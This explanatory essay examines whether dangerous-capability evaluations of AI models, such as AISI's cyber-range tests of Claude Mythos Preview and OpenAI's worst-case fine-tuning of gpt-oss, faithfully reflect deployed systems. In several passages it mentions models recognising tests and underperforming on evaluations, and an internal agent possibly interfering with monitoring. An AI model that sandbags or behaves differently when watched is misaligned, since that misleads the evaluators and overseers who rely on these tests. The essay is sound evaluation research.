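# Faithfulness of AI capability evaluations to the systems that are deployed

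## What dangerous-capability evaluations are for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. They need tests because a model's abilities emerge in training and are not written in by hand. Developers do not know what a model can do until they try it, and sometimes not even then, as *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what protections. How useful a result is for those decisions depends on the test's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the system that people will use.

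In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which tested a model that the US company Anthropic had just announced. The hardest tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. No earlier model had finished the attack, but Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

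### The model and the system around it

Strictly speaking, a model is a set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the program turns an input into an output. People use a system, which is the weights together with everything a developer or user puts around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

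Some of the added parts extend what the weights can do. Instructions set the task, and tools let the model search the web or run code. A scaffold is the software that connects the model to its tools, stores notes for it and lets it try again after an error. The inference budget is the amount of computation the model may use on a task, usually counted in attempts or in tokens, the word fragments models read and write. Other parts, commonly called safeguards, restrict what the system does. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, monitor use and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Refusal training changes the weights, but filters and account rules are separate from them and no longer apply once someone runs the weights elsewhere.

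A score on the cyber range therefore describes the system tested, including its token budget. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance kept rising up to that limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI stops models at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold to keep results comparable from year to year. AISI acknowledged a month later, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that this setup understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the tasks no longer provide an estimate of their limits.

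### One model over time

Developers build a model in stages and keep changing it after release. In pre-training, the model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Post-training then refines it for particular uses. Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between further training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. Any evaluation at this stage runs on a checkpoint, and the model may be trained further afterwards.

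The developer next builds the model into a system, which it may use internally before giving outsiders access. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. A public release can be a chat application, access through a programming interface, or weights that anyone may download, which the developer cannot recall. The developer then updates the system, for example by adding tools or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples.

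Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos Preview. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that Anthropic found the model could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems, and offered it to several organisations before release so that they could secure their own systems. AISI later received a newer checkpoint and ran the range again, and the model completed 6 of 10 attacks. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier one had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's partners received this checkpoint as well. The April figures therefore no longer described the model those partners had. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish the size of the improvement, but the Cooling Tower result also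 suggests that the newer checkpoint is more capable.

AISI had anticipated the problem in October 2024. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* proposed testing a model again when the developer adds tools, fine-tunes it or increases the amount of text it can take in, and also when outsiders publish a better scaffold or find a new way around the safeguards. These outside discoveries let people get more out of the deployed model even though the model itself hasn't changed.

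### From a route to harm to a decision

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators identify a way the system could cause harm, design a task that represents it, try to get the model to do the task, and act on the result.

In the cyber case, a criminal of modest skill who has a foothold in a company's network might use an AI agent (a model in a scaffold that lets it act with little supervision) to gain full control of the network. AISI calls mapping such routes to harm risk modelling and considers it indispensable, because without it nobody can translate a score into an assessment of risk. The route also determines details of the test. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should imitate one, and evaluators could take them from recorded sessions between inexperienced users and AI systems.

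Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real company, so they use a proxy, something they test in place of the real thing. The Last Ones is an elaborate proxy. Simpler ones include question sets that software can grade and "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack chains dozens of steps together, so AISI built the ranges. For risks where the AI system advises a human, evaluators can run an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the system than with existing tools such as internet search.

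Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to perform a task. AISI's methods include rewording prompts, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, fine-tuning on similar problems, bypassing safeguards and building a scaffold. A motivated attacker would try many of the same things. The institute wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the most such an attacker could achieve. Refining these methods on the same tasks used for scoring can inflate the score, so the institute keeps one set of tasks for tuning and another for testing.

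Someone then has to act, and Barnett and Thiergart give the examples of withholding the model from release and stopping its training until the developer has resolved the risk. AISI wanted to settle beforehand which results would cross a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger protective measures. A threshold fixed in advance is harder to dismiss when a launch date is near.

### Who tests, and what depends on the results

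Developers test their own models under Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of the promises in these frameworks are if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use a biological weapon, the developer will add stronger security, limits on access and real-time monitoring. The consequences vary by company. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI would require safeguards for a model with "High" capability and halt development at "Critical" until the safeguards met a stricter standard, while Meta would not release a model it rated "High".

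An evaluation can change how a model is released even if it does not find a danger. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards as a precaution. A developer who wants to release a model without such safeguards needs a reassuring test result, so the decision depends heavily on negative findings.

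Governments joined in 2023, when the UK and the US founded their institutes. Eleven jurisdictions have since followed a similar model, including the EU, India and Singapore, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order establishing a voluntary framework for government tests of frontier models. The UK institute, AISI, warned in 2024 that the science was too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe. It saw its role as checking companies' claims, finding weaknesses that developers might miss and keeping governments informed.

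Independent groups do similar work. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete on their own. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" of its safety work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

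### The inference behind a reassuring result

When a model does badly on the cyber range, evaluators want to conclude that the deployed system lacks the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart observe that the standard procedure implicitly relies on this inference. The inference is valid only if the tested model would succeed at the proxy task whenever the deployed system can do the dangerous thing. For the cyber range, this means that any system able to take over a real company's network would also have to finish The Last Ones under the conditions of the test.

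The implication can fail in several ways. An attacker might use a route that the range does not contain. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could perhaps rule this out for human misuse, if they understand the routes as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to rule it out for an AI system acting on its own, which might succeed by methods no human would use and without the skills that the proxy measures. Weak elicitation can also produce a false negative, a result that misses an ability the system has. The deployed system may also differ from the tested one by having a later checkpoint, a better scaffold or a bigger budget.

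Chance also affects the result. If Mythos Preview's true success rate in April was the 30 percent that AISI observed, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have seen all three fail about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34), and might well have reported that the model could not complete the attack.

The April checkpoint never finished Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. Within weeks the newer checkpoint had completed the whole range. This does not prove that better elicitation would have got the April checkpoint through, since the weights had changed in between. But a company that had relied on the statement "this model cannot attack industrial systems" would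 have had to withdraw it almost at once.

Time pressure makes false negatives more likely. In 2024, AISI described a tiered scheme in which evaluators use automated tests, which take a few days, to decide whether to proceed to expert probing and uplift studies that can take several weeks. AISI did not say how often the automated tests miss a capability, leading evaluators to skip the slower work that would have found it.

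Barnett and Thiergart say regulators should require developers to publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts. If a developer cannot do so, they argue, the results support no claim about the model beyond the specific tests. AISI took a similar approach in November 2024 with a template for "inability" arguments, which helps developers argue that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

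### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues found that the difficulty extends well beyond cyberattacks. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Much of their evidence concerns tests that overstate a system's abilities. Models may have seen the test questions in their training data, and multiple-choice formats let them reach right answers through shortcuts. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

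When testing for dangerous capabilities, the more serious mistake is usually to underestimate what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments, researchers have observed models underperforming on evaluations. Scores also depend heavily on the examples and prompts used, which makes it hard to show with confidence that a system cannot do a given dangerous task.

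The result on The Last Ones may exaggerate how dangerous Mythos Preview is, because the range has no active defenders or defensive software and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already gained access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The result may also understate the danger, because the model was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

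## What makes a test faithful

A test is faithful to the extent that it matches the system of concern in the ways that affect the result. The system of concern is whatever a safety claim is about: a model with its settings, users and surroundings. Renaming the fictional company in The Last Ones, AISI's cyber range, would presumably leave the test as faithful as before, but adding security staff who watch for intruders would change what an attacker has to do.

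How faithful a test is depends on the claim it is used to support. The Last Ones can be a good test for claims about small, neglected company networks, which it resembles fairly closely, but a poor test for claims about a bank's network, which it hardly resembles.

One way to check whether a test matches a deployment is to describe both under the same headings. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses five: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. In AISI's April test, the object was a particular checkpoint in a particular scaffold, the population was a single 32-step attack, the conditions included a limit of 100 million tokens, and the outcome was the number of steps completed. All five could be different for a criminal attack on a real company. Reynolds warns against trusting shared labels, because a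 benchmark's "legal tasks" and a law firm's "legal tasks" may share only the name.

### Reliability and validity

A reliable test gives similar scores when someone repeats it, but it may still be unfaithful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time while systematically leaving out part of what it should measure. A faithful test can also be unreliable, since a capable model might fail a few attempts by chance even on an exact replica of a company's network. More attempts would make the score more reliable but would not correct a mismatch between the test and the deployment.

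Many benchmark builders neglect even the easier problem of measuring statistical uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NIST, the US standards agency, has since used 22 models to show how to estimate the uncertainty and split the variation in scores by source.

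Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) follows a long tradition in educational and psychological testing by treating validity as a property of the inference, not of the test. Its example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The score is the same in both cases, but a claim that goes further beyond what was measured needs more evidence.

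A test has construct validity if it measures the capability it is meant to measure. Psychologists use "construct" for something that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning or hacking skill. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a test can lack construct validity because it leaves out part of the construct or because irrelevant factors affect the score. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives an example of the first problem, in which evaluators test whether a model could copy itself to other computers by setting it isolated subtasks, but never check whether it can combine them. The second problem occurs when a model could do a dangerous task but refuses, and the grader counts the refusal as a failure. The score then partly reflects the model's refusal training instead of its ability.

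Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4 percent of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and that fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Their sample ended in 2024 and covered language-model benchmarks in general. Dangerous-capability testing borrowed its methods from that field, but the review does not establish how well any particular cyber range or biology test performs.

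*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard social science definition of external validity, which is whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. For example, an uplift study might find that an AI system helps biology students plan an experiment. The external validity of that result depends on whether the system would also help professional virologists, and whether next month's version would help the same students. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes a further version of the problem in AI research, where a test that works for humans may not measure the same thing in a machine.

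In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the example of a token limit to show that the line between the two kinds of validity depends on what the evaluator claims to have measured. If a benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a limit that cuts the agent off too early distorts the measurement. Kirgis and colleagues call this a threat to internal validity, meaning the step from score to capability. If the benchmark is meant to measure one model in one scaffold with one budget, the measurement is fine, and the limit is a problem only when someone applies the result to an attacker with more money.

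Salaudeen and colleagues consider it ideal to measure exactly what a claim is about, in the context where the claim should hold. A perfectly faithful test would do that and leave almost nothing to infer. A less faithful test requires more inference, but the conclusion can still be valid if the evaluator has good evidence about how the test differs from that ideal.

### Splitting the gap into parts

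The relationship is easier to examine in symbols. Let S stand for the system, including its weights, scaffold, inference budget and safeguards. Let U stand for the users, with their skills, aims and patience, and E for the environment, which includes the task, the target and any defenders. The outcome is a function of all three:

Y = f(S, U, E)

Y has to be the same quantity in the test and in deployment, such as the probability that an attack on a network succeeds. Subtracting a company's financial losses from the number of steps completed on a cyber range would be meaningless, even if both were on a scale from 0 to 100.

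Write S₀, U₀ and E₀ for the test and S₁, U₁ and E₁ for deployment. The gap between them is f(S₁, U₁, E₁) − f(S₀, U₀, E₀). Banks face a similar problem when two forecasts of loan losses disagree, and Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the usual remedy, which is to change one input at a time and rerun the forecast after each change. Applied to an AI test, this gives one term for each component:

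- System: f(S₁, U₀, E₀) − f(S₀, U₀, E₀)
- Users: f(S₁, U₁, E₀) − f(S₁, U₀, E₀)
- Environment: f(S₁, U₁, E₁) − f(S₁, U₁, E₀)

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the three terms add up exactly to the gap.

For an invented example, suppose that evaluators tested an old checkpoint, with expert users, on an undefended network. The company then releases a newer checkpoint, and the people who misuse it are novices attacking defended networks. An all-knowing observer could fill in the success rate for every combination, in percent:

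| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, undefended network | 30 | 60 |
| Novices, undefended network | 25 | 50 |
| Experts, defended network | 15 | 40 |
| Novices, defended network | 10 | 30 |

The test result (top left) and the rate in deployment (bottom right) are both 30, so the gap is zero, but only because the test's three errors happen to cancel. Replacing the checkpoint adds 30 points, replacing the experts with novices subtracts 10, and adding the defenders subtracts 20.

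Discrepancies that cancel by luck stop cancelling when one of them changes, for example because the developer issues a further update or a criminal group with real expertise takes an interest. Reynolds makes a similar point about combining the results of separate studies, where an evaluator can seldom claim that the discrepancies cancel. But *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two sources of error in OpenAI's forecasts of model misbehaviour could partly offset each other.

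Making a test more faithful can make its score less accurate. If the evaluators in the example replaced their outdated checkpoint with the new one and reran the test, they would report 60, twice the true rate. The new test is more faithful because it matches deployment in one more component, but its score is further from the true rate.

The sizes of the terms also depend on the order of the changes. Starting again from 30, adding the defenders first subtracts 15 points, bringing in the novices subtracts another 5, and replacing the checkpoint last adds 20. The total change is still zero, but the new checkpoint now accounts for 20 points instead of 30. Both figures are correct, because in this example the better checkpoint helps experts on an undefended network more than it helps novices on a defended one. A component whose effect depends on the others has no single effect to report. If the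 components did not interact, every order would give the same answer.

Mei and Lin remove the dependence on order by averaging over all orders, which gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. With three components there are six orders, and the averages here are +25 for the system, −7.5 for the users and −17.5 for the environment. Machine learning researchers had already applied the idea to models whose performance changes from one dataset to another. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) gives a share of zero to any factor that stayed the same or changed without affecting performance. This fits the definition of faithfulness, which ignores differences that have no effect.

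The method has serious practical limits. Three components require eight combinations, but ten would require 1,024, and each might be an expensive test. Grouping the components reduces the number of tests but hides any interactions inside a group. Mei and Lin also require every intermediate combination to be possible and meaningful, and many are neither in dangerous-capability testing. For example, evaluators can't ask real criminals to attack a real bank with last year's checkpoint. The components are also not fully separate, because what users type depends partly on the model's replies and the product's design, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) observes. A better model may also attract different users. Finally, the bottom-right cell of the table is unknown before release, which is why evaluators run the test. The decomposition is therefore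 most useful as a checklist of what could differ, and as a warning that agreement between two totals proves little about the parts.

### Three partial matches

Testing the exact product a developer ships, with every tool and filter in place, does not make up for a lack of construct validity. Suppose the developer gives the product a medical licensing exam to find out whether it could help a criminal break into a network. The score is no use, because the exam has hardly anything to do with hacking.

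The error is easy to spot with an exam but harder with records from actual use. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, discuss the crash reports that US regulators collect on automated cars. The reports cover real cars on real roads, but a company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities to report a crash, and the reports do not come with the mileage needed to correct for that. The counts are useful for spotting incidents but cannot by themselves show which company's cars are safer. Lin and colleagues conclude that evaluators must match the evidence to the claim even when they observe the deployed system directly.

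In another case, a weaker version of the model attacks an exact copy of the real network, with the same defenders and with users of the same skill. The task is the capability of concern, so construct validity is excellent, and the result is true of the weaker version. External validity is in doubt because the stronger version might succeed where the weaker one failed. How much versions differ in practice is an empirical question that improving the copy of the network can't answer.

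The hardest case to judge is a test that copies the real task exactly and runs on the exact system that will ship, but adds one sentence telling the model that this is a test. If the model behaves the same way with and without that sentence, the test is completely faithful. If the sentence makes the model stop trying, or behave better than it otherwise would, the whole result can be invalid. A human reviewer couldn't tell which had happened by comparing the two setups, because that depends on what the model responds to rather than what looks important to people.

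Evaluators can run the task with and without the notice, and a difference in scores would show that the notice matters. Finding no difference would be only limited reassurance, because a model that had recognised the copy from other clues would score the same both times. For good external validity, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* requires researchers to test or control for a model's awareness that it is being evaluated wherever this could affect results.

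### The argument for testing the real system

Many evaluators would prefer to test the real system if they could, and the case for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A release decision concerns a particular system in use.
2. Outcomes depend on features in which proxies differ from that system.
3. Until someone investigates, the size and direction of the effect are unknown.
4. So a result from a proxy needs separate evidence about the differences before it can support the decision.

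*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a language model that scores well on a benchmark. A company can connect the model to a tool that moves money, with an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. The company has to decide whether to release that combination, but the benchmark score covers only one part of it. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes a principle of contextual risk assessment, although it applies to providers of models and not to AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the context in which people will use the model. If a developer publishes the weights, there is no single system in use, and the decision concerns what people will do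 with the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the assessment should then cover the most that a well-resourced outsider could get from the model.

Whether a proxy differs from the deployed system in ways that affect outcomes is an empirical question, and for some proxies the answer will be no. Reynolds describes a case where the difference mattered. Companies selling AI tools for legal research advertised them as free of invented content because the tools looked up their answers in trustworthy databases. When independent researchers tested the finished products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both produced false or unsupported statements on more than 17 percent of queries. The vendors had inferred how the product would behave from a property of one component. Anyone who thinks a particular proxy is close enough can provide the separate evidence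 the conclusion requires by testing both systems and showing that their scores agree.

Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of errors that raised scores and errors that lowered them. Some AI agents solved hacking puzzles by finding the answers on blogs, which made them look more capable than they were. In HCAST, a set of software tasks, a scoring bug led to a 16 percent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because errors can go either way, an evaluator can't treat each score as an upper limit on what a system can do.

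It is not enough to have one good study of the proxy and another of something closer to deployment. Reynolds illustrates this with an invented law firm that uses an AI tool to draft memos. The model answers 90 percent of benchmark questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and a separate study finds that the firm's lawyers catch 99 percent of the fabricated citations in the tool's drafts. Both studies are correct, but one memo in five is still seriously defective because the tool fails to find the most important court ruling on 20 percent of requests. The benchmark didn't test the search because it supplied the texts, and the lawyers were looking for fabricated citations, not missing ones.

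Matching the two studies more carefully does not always solve the problem. In a second example from Reynolds, reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors in drafts from several systems, and a benchmark predicts how many errors each system makes on the same requests. But the better systems mostly make errors of omission, which reviewers tend to miss, while the weaker systems invent citations that anyone can check. The 90 percent average therefore overstates how well review works for the best systems. An evaluator who combined a safeguard's average success rate with a capability score would likewise overstate how well the safeguard works for the most capable models if those models failed in the ways it was worst at catching.

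Testing the real system avoids much of this. Reynolds calls this replacement. For example, a firm that measures errors in its own reviewed memos can decide whether to use the tool for that work without first showing that the underlying model is good at legal reasoning in general. Proxies can still be useful, since evidence about how they differ from the real system may be easy to get. But under this argument, whoever relies on a proxy has the burden of proof, and I see no easy way to shift it.

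### Systems that keep changing

A critic might object that there is no fixed "real system" to test. Developers keep updating their systems after release, and usage changes too. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single deployment than between models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.

The objection is correct that a test of the real system goes out of date, but this does not make the proxy just as good. A result from an old checkpoint in an artificial environment is subject to the same later changes, and the proxy did not match the deployed system to begin with. A claim therefore needs a date and a version. Reynolds includes the period among the five headings for this reason, and says that a result does not carry over to a later build merely because the product has kept its name. An evaluator who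 wants the claim to cover the next six months can test on later cases held back for the purpose, or state in advance which changes would require a new test.

To avoid starting again after every update, Srivastava proposes attaching to each piece of evidence a record of the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. If a developer replaced an output filter, the tests of that filter would lapse, but a measurement of what the model can do without any filter would remain valid. A new checkpoint would put both in doubt. Srivastava says that nobody has yet validated the scheme. It also depends on knowing which components interact. In the invented table above, the value of a new checkpoint changed with the users and the defenders, so a list of dependencies that treated them as separate would count some results as valid after they should have lapsed.

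If a system changes every week and a test takes a month, even the best available test will always be of a slightly old version. The developer can narrow the difference by freezing the system during the test, or by rechecking a few important results just before release.

### Ruling a capability out with a stronger proxy

The better objection is that evaluators sometimes know the direction of the difference between a proxy and the real system. If the proxy is at least as capable, the real system should succeed no more often than the proxy does. So if the proxy's success rate is below some danger threshold, the real system's rate should be too, even if evaluators don't know the size of the difference.

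If a proxy stronger than the real system fails a task, that suggests the real system would fail too, but if the proxy succeeds, the real system may or may not be able to do the same. A weaker proxy's success shows that the real system can do the task, assuming the real system is at least as capable, while its failure shows very little.

The invented table shows how useful a stronger proxy can be. Its highest figure, 60, is for the new checkpoint with expert users on an undefended network. If that figure had been 2, every other combination would have been 2 or less, and the evaluators could have ruled out a serious threat without learning anything about novices or defenders. This reasoning holds only if, in every combination, experts do at least as well as novices and undefended networks are at least as easy as defended ones. A stronger model on an unusually hard network is not a stronger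 proxy, because it might fail due to the network. With the table's figure of 60, the evaluators would know only that the real rate is between 0 and 60, so they might hold back a fairly safe system.

OpenAI used this reasoning before it published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on capture-the-flag puzzles in a coding environment. The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" capability level in both areas. The ordinary gpt-oss would presumably do worse still. Wallace and colleagues say that the results contributed to the decision to release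 gpt-oss.

Testing a proxy that is assumed to be stronger than the deployed system can mislead if the proxy is actually weaker. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's limit. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of one type in a published benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

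Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can have an advantage over attackers when they alone can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. The advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. This is a particular problem for the gpt-oss result, because anyone who downloaded the model could also try fine-tuning it, with better data and as much time as they liked. gpt-oss fell short of o3, which leaves some margin for this, but only if o3's own rating was sound and the ranking on tests holds for real attacks.

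The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* leaves room for this inference. It often calls for at least state-of-the-art methods, but allows a less advanced one if it conclusively rules out the risk. A stronger proxy can meet that standard when the developer has good evidence that it is stronger than the deployed system in every component that affects the result. The objection therefore only slightly weakens the argument for testing the real system, because a proxy still needs separate evidence, in this case that it is the stronger system.

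## Which system is the one of concern

Evaluators have to choose the system of concern before they can judge whether a test is faithful to it. For a single trained model, there are at least three candidates: the product as released, with its safeguards; the most capable version that an attacker, a thief or a skilled user could obtain; and the model that the developer's own staff use before release. Each is relevant to a different threat, and a test that is faithful to one can be a poor guide to another.

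### Three candidates

The released product is the right system to test when the threat is a customer who wants harmful help but has little skill at getting around protections, such as a novice who asks a chatbot about growing a pathogen. A faithful test needs everything between this person and the weights, including the filters, the account rules and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer adds to every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A test of the same weights without those instructions would miss this improvement. The test also needs people who behave like customers, some of whom will rephrase a request after a refusal.

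The most capable obtainable form matters when the threat is someone with more skill or more access. A criminal group that steals the weights can run the model without filters and train it further. A skilled user of a closed product can do neither, but can still write better prompts, build a scaffold and look for gaps in the safeguards. The most capable form therefore depends on the attacker's skills, money and time, so evaluators must specify which attacker they have in mind, and a faithful test gives the model everything that attacker could give it.

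The model a company uses internally is the system of concern for threats that don't involve customers. An AI agent that writes the company's code might damage its systems or interfere with monitoring, or an employee might misuse the agent. To assess these threats faithfully, evaluators need to test the checkpoint that staff use, with the same permissions, tools and monitoring, on the long, messy tasks that staff give it.

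A worst-case test of an attacker's version does not necessarily cover internal use. An internal agent may be stronger because it can have newer weights and starts with access to company systems that an outsider would have to break into.

### Why METR tests more than the shipped model

METR recommends measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, instead of testing it as shipped. One reason is that people may modify the model if the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them or employees can alter them. METR would want the stronger test even if the weights were perfectly secure, because it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools will achieve, and a popular product has many users trying different approaches. METR also worries that an outside evaluator may suspect the developer of adjusting the model to fail the particular tasks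 in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. A serious effort to make the model succeed makes this kind of cheating harder.

Evaluators cannot do all the work that users will eventually do, so METR proposes that they first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. They would then sort the model's remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

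Some failures are "spurious", meaning that a small fix would remove them on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions and a refusal on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would probably remove. Evaluators fix these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Other failures are "real", such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to reduce these on a separate set of practice tasks, but any that still occur in the test count against the model. METR also allows for tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on one task would hurt on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks.

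How evaluators sort the failures can make a large difference to the score. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks, completes 6, refuses 5, fails 2 because of software bugs and fails 7 for lack of skill. As shipped, it scores 30 percent. If the evaluators count the refusals and bugs as successes, it scores 65 percent (13 of 20). Fixing the causes of the refusals and bugs and rerunning those seven tasks would give a figure in between, which is more accurate but takes more work. METR had not yet run a full evaluation by this method when it published the advice, and it described its categories as informed guesses.

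### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model is a version of a model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Customers cannot buy it, so it is less like the product than the product's own weights are. It can still be closer to the system of concern, because a refusal shows only how a model responds when asked in a certain way, and an attacker will try to make it comply.

One of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss, OpenAI's model with downloadable weights, asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20 percent. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. After further training, which included removing the refusals, the model scored above the experts. The zero was accurate for someone who uses the released model unchanged, but it did not measure the model's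 knowledge of biology.

A helpful-only test can also strengthen a reassuring result. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, so its test didn't show whether it was able to. The helpful-only version tried and fell well below the necessary level, so an attacker who got past the refusals probably could not have used the model to run such a campaign. The same kind of test was less reassuring for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version scored in the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but called this inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people.

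Testing the ordinary product is sometimes enough, if it rarely refuses. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the closed model o3 in biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3, without refusal training, as an upper estimate of what someone could get from the product by evading its refusals or splitting a harmful question into harmless ones. In cybersecurity, they tested the version that customers had, because o3 refused only 0.7 percent of the time and refusal training hardly affected the scores.

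Testing a helpful-only model gives an upper estimate of what attackers could get from the system only if they cannot retrain the weights. Removing refusals does not teach a model anything new about biology or hacking, but someone who holds the weights can train it further in those subjects. Evaluators who are worried about the weights being stolen or published therefore have to account for this further training too.

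### Fine-tuning an open model for the worst case

Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards on models with downloadable weights are much easier to remove than those on closed models, although many users will lack the skill or the motive. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode safeguards, so some users will weaken them without meaning to. The framework predicts that deliberate misuse of frontier models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power.

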